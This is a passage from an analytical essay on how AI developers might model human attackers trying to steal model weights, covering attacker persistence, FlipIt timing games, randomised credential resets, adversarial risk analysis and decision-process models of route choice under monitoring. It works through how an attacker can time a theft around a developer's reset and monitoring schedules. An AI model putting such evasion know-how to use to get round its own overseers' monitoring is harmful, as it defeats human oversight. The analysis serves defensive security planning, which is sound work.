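Giving up after detection is one source of such a probability. Return to the attacker who wins one stay in three and otherwise has to start from the beginning, and let it give up after each discovery with probability g. Its chance of ever succeeding is

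(1/3) / (1/3 + g · 2/3).

The attacker's chance of eventually getting the weights is 33% if discovery always ends the attack (g = 1) and 100% if the attacker always returns (g = 0). Even a small g matters over many attempts. When g is 10%, one attacker in six never gets the weights.

Limited money has a similar effect. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the attacker stops when no remaining action is sure to fit within its budget. In their example of a thief who swaps an electronic tag in a shop, the probability of success is 84% by time 100 and 95% by both time 200 and time 400. They do not explain why it levels off, but the budget is a likely reason.

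A state is unlikely to run out of money for a target it considers a priority, and Midnight Blizzard and Storm-0558 both kept trying after Microsoft discovered them. But a group that gives up after discovery leaves no second intrusion to report, so we cannot infer from such cases how often states persist. A state may also lose interest in a model because it obtains equivalent weights from another developer or because the model becomes obsolete. So the probability that a state never steals a particular model could plausibly stay above zero over time, even if the state never stops attacking the company. That assumption would be harder to justify for a target that keeps its value for decades, such as a power grid.

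### Telling learning from shared difficulty

In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a kind of data that can reveal learning: repeated attempts by applicants for US health research grants, startup founders and terrorist organisations. The terrorism data covers 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations, and they counted an attack as a success if it killed somebody. For failed attempts, they had a separate measure of quality, such as a grant application's score or the number of people an attack wounded.

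In all three datasets, the last failure before a success was on average better than the first failure, though for startups the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level. Pure chance would not produce such an improvement. But runs of failures were also longer than chance predicts, and learning alone would make them shorter. The long runs could occur because some cases are harder than others and keep failing. Yin and colleagues checked for initial differences and found that those who eventually succeeded had done about as well on their first attempt as those who did not.

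They explain the pattern with a model in which each attempt has many components. For each component, the agent either makes a new version or reuses the best one from its last k attempts. If k is below a threshold, good versions get lost and improvement soon stalls. If k is above it, attempts keep getting better and come faster. In the data, the intervals between failures shrank for those who eventually succeeded and showed no clear trend for the others. The two groups were broadly similar in size and had failed about equally often, so counting failures would not have distinguished them.

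Intruders differ from grant applicants, but similar records would be useful for studying them. These would cover every attempt by one team on one target, including how far each got and when it took place. The order of successes and failures could also help show whether an attacker is learning. If attempts share a fixed difficulty, a success followed by a failure and a failure followed by a success are equally likely, at 11% each with the Beta distribution above. For the learning attacker, the probability is 14% for a success followed by a failure and 24% for the reverse.

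Public reports seldom contain any of this. They cover only the attempts that somebody noticed, attributed to a group and chose to publish, which leaves out most early failures. They rarely record how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Companies also normally strengthen their defences after removing an intruder, so a team that learns may show no improvement, and one that learns nothing may seem to be getting worse. Holm's records cannot fill the gap because they follow computers, not attackers. An analyst who knows only that the same group has failed four times has little basis for choosing between an 8% and a 60% chance of success on the fifth attempt.

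## What if the attacker acts by the defender's schedule?

An attacker that knows the defender's routine can plan around it. If a company changes its passwords every 90 days, a thief who steals one the day after a change can use it for almost three months. The standard model of this problem is FlipIt, a two-player game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues introduced in a 2013 paper. It came from the research laboratory of RSA, a security company that intruders had breached in 2011.

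### The rules of FlipIt

A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a whole network. Either can move at any moment. A move gives the player control immediately and has a fixed cost. For the defender, a move might be a password reset, and for the attacker, a new theft of the password. Moves are hidden, so a player learns who was in control only by moving, and sometimes pays for a move while already in control. The game never ends, and each player tries to maximise

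benefit = share of time in control − cost of a move × moves per day.

The cost is measured in days of control, so a move that costs 5 pays only if it wins more than five days of control on average. Three kinds of strategy matter here:

- A player with a periodic strategy moves at a fixed interval, after choosing the time of the first move at random.
- A player with a renewal strategy draws each interval independently from the same distribution, for instance an exponential one.
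- A player with a last-move strategy learns, each time it moves, when the opponent last moved, and uses this to decide when to move next.

### Fixed intervals

Periodic play beats every other renewal strategy with the same average interval, provided the opponent also uses a periodic or renewal strategy. Whoever moved last is in control, so each player wants its own last move to be recent. If a player's intervals have mean μ and distribution function F, the chance that its last move came within the past z days is, in the long run,

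(1/μ) ∫₀ᶻ (1 − F(x)) dx ≤ z/μ.

A periodic strategy reaches this upper limit for every z up to μ, so no other strategy with the same mean interval keeps the last move as recent. If resets come every 30 days, at a random moment the last reset was 15 days ago on average. That average rises to 30 days if the intervals are exponential with the same mean, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one.

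This result holds only while the opponent doesn't know the timing. A last-move attacker soon works out the defender's period and then moves immediately after every reset, which gives it control almost all the time. The defender still spends resources on the resets but gets almost no benefit from them.

The defender can still win by resetting often enough to make attacks unprofitable. Against fixed resets, a blind attacker gains half an interval of control on average, so it gives up once the interval is shorter than twice the time needed to recoup the cost of an attack. An informed attacker gains the whole interval and gives up only when the interval is shorter than the recoup time itself. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* applies this to a company with 10,000 keys that protect constantly changing documents. An attack costs $10,000, and each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year, so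 the attacker recoups the cost in three months. The company therefore has to replace its keys every three months to deter an informed attacker, but if it hides the schedule, replacing them every six months is enough, which halves the cost of deterrence.

Schedules are hard to hide, though. Bowers and colleagues point out that the interval between password resets is usually company policy, which an attacker will generally know. An attacker can also infer the interval. In *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, the attacker notices some of the resets and takes the greatest common divisor of the gaps between them. If it notices resets on days 60, 150 and 210, the gaps are 90 and 60 days, so the interval is probably 30 days.

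A computer program can learn the right time to move with no prior knowledge of its opponent. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) trained one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. Against a periodic opponent, it learned to move immediately after each of the opponent's moves. But it needed many moves to learn this, and in the game the only penalty for a wasted move is its fee. A real intruder also risks discovery with each move, so a state-level team would probably prefer to learn the schedule by reading the defender's policy.

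### Random intervals

If the defender draws its intervals from an exponential distribution, knowing the time of the last reset tells the attacker nothing about the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the best last-move strategy is then periodic, unless attacks cost so much that the attacker should stay out. The attacker's prospects are the same after every move, so the best waiting time is the same too. If resets come at rate λ and a move costs the attacker k, its best interval δ satisfies

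e^(−λδ)(1 + λδ) = 1 − λk.

Suppose the defender resets every 30 days on average and each move reduces the attacker's payoff by the equivalent of five days of control. In this table, the blind attacker knows the average interval but not the date of any reset.

| Resets | Attacker | Attacker's best interval | Share of time in control | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | Blind | 17 days | 71% | 42% |
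| Every 30 days | Informed | 30 days, right after each reset | 100% | 83% |
| Exponential, mean 30 days | Either | 22 days | 71% | 48% |

A blind attacker is in control 71% of the time here whether the defender resets at random or on a schedule, but random resets greatly reduce an informed attacker's time in control. A defender whose resets are memoryless can also lead an attacker to act at very regular intervals. Volt Typhoon's regular credential thefts at one victim would be the best reply to resets it could not predict, though we can't tell from one case whether that was the reason.

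Randomising helps less if attacks are cheap. In an illustrative example from Bowers and colleagues, control of a company email account is worth $2 a day to either side, a reset costs the company $17, and stealing the password costs the attacker $10. With fixed 90-day resets, an informed attacker is always in control, and the company loses about 19 cents a day on resets. With the best exponential schedule, which resets every 116 days on average, the company gains 14 cents a day, but the attacker still makes $1.46 a day after costs.

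The defender can also do better than the exponential schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues simulated a delayed exponential, in which the defender waits a fixed time after each reset and then an exponentially distributed time before the next. Over a range of costs, this raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%. When an attack cost twice as much as a reset, the attacker stayed out under both schedules, but the delayed one needed a reset only every 18 time units on average instead of every 10. The delay avoids resets that come so soon after the last one that the attacker has had little chance to get in. Van Dijk and colleagues left open which renewal strategy is best against a last-move attacker, and nobody has proved an answer.

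### An attack that needs ten days

In FlipIt a move takes effect instantly, but a real theft takes time. Suppose an attacker needs ten undisturbed days to copy a file, and the developer resets all access every 30 days on average. A blind attacker starts at a random moment, while an informed one sees each reset and starts right after it.

| Reset schedule, all averaging 30 days | Blind attacker succeeds | Informed attacker succeeds |
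|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every 30 days | 67% | 100% |
| Exponential | 72% | 72% |
| Five quiet days, then exponential with mean 25 | 68% | 82% |
| A draw every tenth day, with a one-in-three chance of a reset | 67% | 67% |

The blind attacker succeeds 67% of the time against fixed resets, and no schedule with the same average interval can lower that rate. A reset spoils only thefts that began in the ten days before it, so one reset every 30 days on average can spoil at most a third of the possible starting times. Exponential resets spoil only 28%, because some fall less than ten days apart and spoil some of the same starting times.

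The delayed exponential does worse than the plain one against an informed attacker here, although it did better in FlipIt. Both now have the same average interval, so the delay no longer reduces the number of resets. This attacker can also use all five quiet days because it sees resets without having to move. In FlipIt, the attacker has to move to learn about resets, and each move lowers its score.

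The ten-day draw does best in the table because it matches the length of the theft. If the theft takes only nine days, an informed attacker can start right after a draw and finish before the next one, with no risk of a reset. Against exponential resets, the same nine-day theft succeeds 74% of the time. A developer that does not know how long a theft takes could instead draw daily, with a one-in-thirty chance of a reset each time. An informed attacker would then succeed at the ten-day theft about 71% of the time.

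In this example, the time until the next interruption is memoryless because the developer made it so. The exponential distribution is correct for the resets however patient, well informed or calculating the attacker is. It describes the developer's own procedure, so an analyst can use it without a theory of how attackers behave. The previous section assumed that the developer discovers intruders at a constant rate, and random searches are one way to make that assumption roughly true. The resets and searches do not make the attacker's own step times exponential.

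The procedure has to be random in practice, too. If staff carry out resets only on weekdays, an attacker who needs two days can start on Saturday morning and face no resets.

### When fixed intervals are better

Randomness stops helping the defender if the theft takes longer than the interval between resets. If the attacker needs 40 undisturbed days, resetting every 30 days always stops the theft. Exponential resets with the same average interval let 26% of attempts through, and an attacker that starts again after every reset succeeds after 84 days on average. For the ten-day theft, the schedule matters little if the attacker always starts again. The attacker then needs 11.9 days on average against exponential resets, and 11.7 against fixed ones if it first starts at a random moment.

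A similar result holds in games where attacks take time. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) describes a variant by Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags in which the attacker sees every reset at once but takes a random amount of time to get back in. The defender does best to reset at regular intervals, and the attacker does best to start again immediately after each reset, if attacking is worthwhile at all. The attacker therefore doesn't need to predict the next reset. If the interval is x and the attack takes time a, the attacker is in control for max(0, x − a). This time grows more than proportionally with x, so a mixture of long and short intervals gives the attacker more time than equal intervals with the same average.

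Suppose resets average 30 days apart and the attacker takes an exponentially distributed time, averaging 10 days, to get back in. The attacker is then in control 68% of the time if the intervals between resets are fixed and 75% if they are exponentially distributed. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) extends the analysis to several resources and limited budgets, and again pairs a periodic defence with an attacker that does not adapt.

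The two sets of results differ because they make different assumptions about what a reset destroys. If the attacker can prepare in advance and take over as soon as a reset ends, it gains from knowing the date, and the defender should randomise the timing. If every reset forces the attacker to start over, fixed intervals are better. State teams seem to fit partly into both cases. Storm-0558 tried other routes almost immediately after Microsoft invalidated its key, but the record doesn't show that those routes worked.

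Feng and colleagues study a case in between, where the attacker needs time only to notice the reset and then takes over instantly. They recommend exponential resets, but their formula for the attacker's payoff seems to be wrong. It subtracts the average time to notice from the average interval between resets. Exponential resets are memoryless, so an attacker that has just noticed one can still expect a full average interval before the next. If resets come every 30 days on average and noticing takes ten days on average, with both times exponential, the attacker is in control 75% of the time, while their formula gives 50%. The error also makes deterrence look too easy. If a move is worthwhile to the attacker only when it gains more than five days of control, their formula implies that resets every 15 days are enough to keep it out, but they would have to come every five days.

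### Copied weights

Van Dijk and colleagues present FlipIt as a model of attackers who want persistent control of a target rather than a "one-time mission". Copying a finished set of model weights is a one-time mission, because the attacker keeps the copy even if the defender regains control of the network.

FlipIt deters attackers mainly through frequent resets, which work in the example with 10,000 keys because each new key ends the attacker's income from the old one. But a thief with a copy of the weights loses nothing at the next reset, so an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success times the value of the weights exceeds the cost of trying. If the weights are worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, the developer has to keep the chance of success below 0.1% to deter it. For the ten-day theft, resets at exponentially distributed intervals would have to come every 1.4 days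 on average.

Resets that are always less than ten days apart would stop the same theft, however much the weights are worth and even if the attacker knows the dates. For a one-off theft, the longest possible interval therefore matters more than whether the attacker can predict the resets. A developer could limit the interval and also keep it unpredictable by drawing each one at random between, say, five and nine days.

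That defence relies on two assumptions that are hard to check. The first is that the theft takes at least ten days, which is a claim about the attacker's speed and needs its own evidence. The second is that the attacker can't steal the file in pieces, since an attacker that keeps part of the file after each reset can finish in several visits.

The second assumption, which FlipIt shares, is that every reset removes the attacker completely. Van Dijk and colleagues do suggest an extension in which moves sometimes fail. Suppose the developer resets access every eight days, and each reset has an 80% chance of removing an intruder. An attacker who starts right after a reset has to survive only one more to finish, so each attempt has a 20% chance of success. If resets fail independently, the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If every reset misses the same hidden point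 of access, it succeeds on its first attempt.

FlipIt fits better if the attacker wants continuing access to a developer's work, including each new model. Shorter periods of control then mean fewer stolen models. But the share of time in control is only a rough measure of the damage, because an attacker in control for 5% of the year could copy every important model if it chose the right days.

### Patience and recent work

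FlipIt values a day of control ten years from now the same as one today. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues, in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, discount later gains and costs by a constant factor per unit of time. In their game, an attacker leaves an undefended resource alone if taking it costs at least −1/ln(d), where d is the discount factor for one day's delay. This threshold is about 100 days of control for an attacker who discounts by 1% a day, and about 1,000 days for one who discounts by 0.1%. A high attack cost may therefore deter criminals but not a patient state. The same rule applies if the discount represents a model's loss of value as newer ones appear, so rapid obsolescence protects the model.

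Discounting also makes the game's predictions less definite. With the same costs and discount factors, the game can have up to three equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. In one example with periodic play, the defender's benefit is 0, 0.38 or 0.69, depending on which equilibrium the players reach. The example has a very patient attacker and a very impatient defender, and Merlevede and colleagues note that most combinations give only one equilibrium.

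*BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game, but builds on the version in which both players move periodically with random phases, partly because the benefit formulas are then linear. In that version, the attacker does not use the time of the defender's last move. *Efficient State Estimation of a Networked FlipIt Model* (2025) estimates who controls what in a network. In theoretical and simulation results, its fast algorithm comes close to a method known to be optimal, though limits on its error remain unproven. A defender with such estimates could reset access when it suspects an intruder instead of following a schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that a defender who uses feedback can do strictly better against a last-move attacker.

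These games have rarely been compared with records of real attacks. *When to Invest in Security* (2017) found no earlier research that connected the timing of real security incidents to games of this kind. Zheng and colleagues propose a method for learning the distribution of attack times while defending. The defender learns how long an attack took only if it succeeded before the next reset, so longer intervals between resets provide more information. The method assumes that compromises are frequent, as with user accounts on a large social network, and that the attacker does not control attack times. Neither assumption holds for a developer facing one state-level team.

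## Can a probability distribution stand for an adversary's choice?

A developer that resets access at random intervals knows the distribution of those intervals because it chose it, but it does not choose what the attacker does. Risk analysts in the United States have argued since about 2008 over whether probabilities can describe terrorists' decisions, mostly to decide which targets to protect. Much of the argument also applies to when an attacker acts. It suggests that a probability can serve as a forecast of an opponent's choice, but that the analyst has to recalculate it for each defence under consideration.

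### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. One common version multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs) and consequence (the damage a successful attack does).

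Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that methods based on this formula can misdirect spending on defence. One problem is that the three numbers may be correlated. Suppose a target is weak on half of all days, when an attack has a 90% chance of success, and strong on the others, when the chance is 10%. An attacker who strikes on half of all days, picked at random, succeeds on 25% of days, which is what the formula gives with the average vulnerability of 50%. An attacker who strikes on every weak day and no others attacks just as often but succeeds on 45% of days.

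The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) also criticized the department's work. It found mathematical mistakes and probability models far more detailed than the data could support, and it questioned how the department had modelled terrorist behaviour.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the method by arguing that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorists, earthquakes or machines. Littlewood and colleagues had similarly defended probabilities in computer security by treating them as the owner's beliefs.

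Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with a series of small counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, the attacks the experts thought most likely have a probability of zero. If it instead trusts the experts and picks the attack they ranked first, their prediction comes true whatever the ranking was. The same estimate can therefore make itself wrong or right, depending on the attacker's decision rule, which the formula does not include.

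A forecast of timing can be self-defeating in the same way. Suppose a developer can guard its model weights closely in only one of two months, and a theft succeeds with probability 20% in the guarded month and 80% in the other. If the developer predicts an attack in March, guards March, and the attacker finds out, the attacker will strike in April and have an 80% chance of success. But some forecasts stay accurate even when the attacker knows them. If the developer picks the month by a secret coin toss, the attacker has a 50% chance of success in either month, and knowing the developer's method doesn't help it. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. An analyst therefore has to take the attacker's reaction into account, but can still use probabilities to do so.

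### An attacker who does research first

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who never sees the defender's estimates but learns something the defender does not know. The attacker has two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance, and has the resources for only one. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. Since B looks better to the attacker, under a conventional analysis the defender should defend only against B.

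Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it learns B will succeed and chooses B. Otherwise it chooses A. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. In the last row, the attacker can investigate both plans and prefers A if both would work.

| What the attacker can find out | Defend only against B | Defend against both |
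|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The recommendation changes if the attacker can do research, but each row is still an ordinary calculation with the defender's own probabilities. If the defender believes the attacker can investigate B with probability q, and otherwise can investigate nothing, defending against both is better when q exceeds 62.5%. So the example refutes the assumption that the attacker knows only what the defender knows, but not the practice of assigning probabilities to what the attacker might find out.

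Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible. But when the defender does not know what research the attacker can do, they doubt that any single q is correct and recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists the probabilities consistent with what it knows and picks the defence whose worst expected loss across them is smallest. Here that means defending against both plans, which doubles the expected deaths if the attacker cannot find out anything.

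A state-level attacker that is already inside a network can do this kind of research for months. It can learn when staff are away or which route the developer has stopped watching, and then choose when to attack.

### Patience and old records

Brown and Cox give an example about timing in which the attacker strikes only on a day when its chance of success is at least p. A patient attacker sets p close to 1. If the chance on each day is an independent draw, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, the attacker waits 1/(1 − p) days on average, counting the day of the attack, and succeeds with probability (1 + p)/2. Raising p from 50% to 99% lengthens the average wait from two days to 100 and raises the probability of success from 75% to 99.5%.

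As in Axelrod and Iliev's example, the wait is memoryless, and a fixed distribution fits it as long as conditions stay the same. It can fail when the defender changes something. Suppose an attacker strikes only when its chance of success is at least p = 40%, which happens on 60% of days, and succeeds in 70% of its attacks. If better defences halve the chance of success on every day, the attacker strikes on only 20% of days and succeeds in 45% of its attacks. An analyst who holds the threat constant would instead predict attacks on 60% of days, with a 35% success rate. After this change, an attacker with p at 90% would never strike unless it lowered its standard.

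Past data can also mislead because attackers of different skill may choose different attacks. In an invented set of records, Brown and Cox give type A attacks a success rate of 46% and type B attacks 11%, so A looks like the weakness to fix. But elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers carried out most of the B attacks. Within each group, B succeeds more often than A, at 91% versus 50% for elite attackers and 10% versus 5% for ordinary ones. If the defender strengthens A and both groups move to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. An analyst who estimates the speed of each route from past intrusions could make the same mistake, because a route may look fast only because the best teams chose it.

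### Can analysts allow for knowledge they lack?

Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot condition on knowledge they do not have, and that the attacker's action probabilities may then be mathematically unmeasurable.

That claim is too strong as it stands. If the attacker knows which of several situations i is the real one, the defender can still average over them:

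P(action) = Σ P(i) · P(action | i).

This calculation requires a probability for every situation, including those the defender has not thought of, and it is only as good as the analyst's judgement of each. Brown and Cox cite evidence that expert forecasts of political and military decisions tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. They also quote an evaluation of a US early-warning system for political crises, which had targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Simple models came close to both targets by using past values of the events they were predicting and a few fixed facts, such as a country's population. Models that rely only on past values miss every beginning and end of a conflict, by definition. A forecast that an attacker will do nothing next month can have the same defect. If the attacker acts in one month out of 50, repeating that forecast every month is right 98%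 of the time but misses the attack.

### Deriving the probability from the attacker's decision

Cox proposed a two-level calculation instead of the formula. In a passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, he describes a defender who predicts the attacker's best response to each defence and then chooses the defence accordingly. The defender has to know what the attacker wants to make these predictions.

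Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) proposed a method for a defender who doesn't, called adversarial risk analysis. The analyst describes the attacker's goals and beliefs by probability distributions, draws one combination at random, and works out what an attacker of that kind would do against a given defence d. Repeating this many times gives a probability for each action a:

P(a | d) = Pr(a maximises Σ Pₐ(o | a, d) · Uₐ(o)).

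The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Pₐ is the attacker's estimate of each outcome's probability and Uₐ is the outcome's value to the attacker, both drawn at random. The defender then chooses the defence d with the best expected result for itself. The method keeps Ezell's idea that a probability expresses the analyst's uncertainty, and it addresses Cox's objection by making the probability depend on the defence.

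This applies to timing in the earlier example, where an intruder can steal the current weights or wait for a new model. With the figures used there, the intruder waits only if the new model is worth at least 2.8 times as much to it as the current one. If the developer does not know this ratio and considers every value from 1 to 5 equally likely, the probability that the intruder waits is 56%.

Those figures are based on an 80% chance that unused access survives the wait. If the developer searches harder for idle intruders and lowers that chance to 70%, the required ratio rises to 3.7 and the probability of waiting falls to 32%. The searches remove some intruders but cause others to steal the current weights immediately. If the searches also cut the chance that access survives a theft by ten percentage points, the intruder's decision stays the same. An analyst who used one fixed distribution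 for the delay would miss both effects.

Supporters of adversarial risk analysis also compare it with game theory. Standard games assume that the players know each other's aims and reason almost perfectly, and *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) objects that this leads to pessimistic and expensive defences. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, add that a game can have several equilibria, which leaves the defender without a clear forecast. Adversarial risk analysis also needs fewer estimates. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), it requires n − 1 probability distributions for a simple game with n players, while Bayesian game theory, which covers players with incomplete information, requires n(n − 1). A developer facing four attackers would therefore need four distributions instead of 20.

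Those four distributions are still hard to obtain. The analyst has to decide how the attacker reasons, and *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) considers several kinds of opponent, including one that behaves at random. An attacker who reasons about the defender's plans needs its own model of the defender, which may include a model of the attacker, and the analyst has to choose how many of these layers to include. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) also notes that uncertainty about the attacker's preferences typically calls for a computationally intensive simulation. With 50 candidate defences and 10,000 randomly drawn attackers, the analyst has to solve half a million decision problems.

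### Leaving the choice open

An analyst can also ask how well the attacker could do, without predicting what the attacker will choose. The usual tool is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices added. In each state the attacker picks one of the available actions, and that action determines the probability of each possible next state.

The analyst computes the highest probability of success over all strategies by working backwards from the deadline. Let Vₙ(s) be the best chance of reaching the goal from state s with n days left. With no time left, V₀ is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. For each earlier day, and every state short of the goal,

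Vₙ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′).

Suppose an attacker has 30 days and two routes to the weights, each taking an exponentially distributed time. The fast route has a mean of 10 days but can't succeed while the developer's monitoring is heightened. The quiet route has a mean of 40 days and works under either level of monitoring. The developer heightens its monitoring for the whole period with probability one half. Under normal monitoring, the fast route succeeds within 30 days with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The quiet route succeeds within 30 days with probability 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%.

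| Strategy | Success within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Always fast | 48% |
| Always quiet | 53% |
| Fast for 11 days, then quiet | 59% |
| Observe the monitoring, then choose | 74% |

An attacker who can see the monitoring level takes the fast route when monitoring is normal and the quiet route when it is heightened, for an average of (95% + 53%)/2 = 74%. An analyst who assigns each route a fixed probability, regardless of the monitoring level, gets between 48% and 53%.

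The third strategy requires the attacker to observe only their own lack of success. After 11 days without a result on the fast route, the probability that monitoring is normal has fallen from 50% to 25%, and from then on the quiet route is the better choice. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt on the fast route carries no penalty. No strategy does better without seeing the monitoring, so seeing it adds 15 percentage points here. Comparing 74% with the 53% for always taking the quiet route would overstate the benefit.

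The attacker's strategy also affects how much the developer gains from more monitoring. Raising the probability of heightened monitoring from 50% to 80% cuts the chance of success from 48% to 19% for an attacker who always takes the fast route, but only from 74% to 61% for one who observes first. A model that assumes the fast route would therefore overestimate the effect on the observant attacker by more than a factor of two.

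If the monitoring changes during the 30 days, the attacker can keep adjusting. Suppose each monitoring level lasts an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 10 days, and the fast route only pauses while monitoring is heightened. An attacker who switches routes with the monitoring succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 70% for one who always takes the fast route. The attacker loses nothing by switching in this model, because memoryless step times mean there is no progress to lose.

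### Timed models that include choice

Several security models add choices to attack trees. Many use timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks that the model can reset. As Arcile and André explain, a guard on a transition sets when a move is allowed, and an invariant on a state can force the system to leave it. Timed automata suit an attacker who waits. If the guard for a theft requires at least five days inside the network and no invariant applies, the attacker can begin on day 5, on day 500 or never, and the model assigns no probabilities to these options.

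The models differ in how much of this freedom they keep, and *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) keeps the most. It leaves the duration and cost of each step unknown and computes all the values for which an attack can succeed. For example, an attack that consists of entry and then theft, with a 30-day limit, can succeed only if the two durations add up to 30 days or less. The developer then has to judge whether any attacker is that fast, which may be easier than estimating a rate.

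| Model | Who chooses | What the chooser sees | Still random, with fixed probabilities | What the analyst computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Value of Attack-Defence Diagrams* (2016) | Attacker and defender, at any stage | State of the game | Step times and outcomes | Result when both play well |
| *Modelling Attack-defense Trees Using Timed Automata* (2016) | Nobody freely, since the attacker picks steps by set probabilities | Steps completed and defences in place | Next step, its duration and its outcome | Chance of success and expected cost |
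| Jensen and colleagues | The same, with adjustable settings for the attacker | The same | The same, for each setting | Also the settings with the lowest cost |
| Aslanyan and colleagues | Defender, then attacker, in each phase | Results of earlier phases | Whether an action succeeds | Best strategies for each side |
| André and colleagues | Attacker | Not modelled as an observation | Nothing | Durations and costs that allow an attack |
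| Tan and colleagues | Attacker | Whether each attempt worked | Chance of passing each control | Plan with the highest value |

The 2016 paper on attack-defence diagrams treats the conflict as a stochastic timed game, in which two players make choices but the duration and success of each step are random. This model comes closest to the state intrusions on record, because the defender can respond during the attack and the attacker can respond in turn. Aslanyan and colleagues also model a game between two players, but their phases only order events and don't give them durations in days. Their method can find the best response to a failed first phase, but it can't calculate the probability of theft by day 30.

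Jensen and colleagues restrict the attacker's choices in stages. They first ask whether an attacker who may choose any available step can succeed at all. They then give each step a shortest and a longest duration and ask whether the attacker can finish by a deadline. If entry takes 10 to 60 days and theft takes 5 to 30, the attacker can finish by day 15 but no earlier, which is a guarantee for the defender provided that the intervals are right. To obtain a probability, they add a distribution for each duration and another for the attacker's next step, and these distributions replace all of the attacker's decisions.

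The probabilities for the next step can depend on the defences in place, so an analyst could write the observant attacker's rule into this model and get the 74%, but running the simulation would not reveal the rule. Jensen and colleagues partly address this by giving the attacker adjustable settings and comparing the results statistically, which finds the best attacker among those the analyst has described.

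The adaptive attackers in Tan and colleagues' 2026 paper and in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) respond to what happens, but the analyst still needs probabilities for each attempt's possible outcomes.

### What it costs to model choice

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each state specifies which steps the attacker has completed and which defences are active, so every additional step or defence doubles the number of possible states. The 14 steps of the Stuxnet tree give about 16,000 combinations. The payment system with more than 90 steps, which Arnold and colleagues analysed without attacker choices, would give over 10²⁷.

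Simulation avoids listing the states, but it is not exhaustive, as Arcile and André note. It also requires choosing an attacker's strategy to simulate. About 7,400 simulated attacks are enough to estimate the observant attacker's 74% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, but they would not show whether a better strategy exists.

Hidden information makes the calculation harder still, because a real attacker has to infer the monitoring level from the signs it sees. In the two-route example, an attacker that acts on its inference and is right 80% of the time has a 64% chance of success. If it is right less than about 56% of the time, it does better by always taking the quiet route. In a larger model, the analyst would have to track everything the attacker might believe at each point, and the range of possible beliefs is continuous.

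The maximum also depends on an assumption about what the attacker wants. Suppose taking the fast route under heightened monitoring always exposes the attacker. With an 80% reliable reading, this happens in one attempt in ten. An attacker who considers exposure more than about 1.2 times as bad as success is good does better by ignoring the reading and always taking the quiet route. Nobody outside the attacker's organisation knows that ratio. An attacker who only maximises the chance of theft by a deadline also has no reason to wait for a more valuable model. An analyst who expects such patience therefore has to estimate what each model is worth to the attacker.

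A developer that plans for the 74% chance assumes that the attacker always knows the monitoring level, and may spend too much if the attacker knows less. The attacker's chance could also be higher than 74%, because there may be a third route that the analyst left out. Still, the calculation can guide decisions that a fixed distribution can't. In the two-route example, hiding the monitoring level lowers the attacker's best chance from 74% to 59%. Without secrecy, the developer would have to use heightened monitoring about 86% of the time for the same reduction.

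## Do time-to-compromise figures mislead AI developers' security planning?

The main planning frameworks for securing model weights base their security levels on the attacker's resources and the defences needed to stop such an attacker, not on attack times. The worry about time-to-compromise figures therefore concerns a use that someone might propose rather than a documented practice. That use is worth examining because developers face several decisions for which a figure in days would be convenient.

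### How planners describe the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attack operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Several later plans use this scheme. The figures below are rough upper limits.

| Category | People | Time they spend | Budget | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | None |
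| OC2, opportunistic professionals | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | None |
| OC3, criminal groups and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | None for outsiders |
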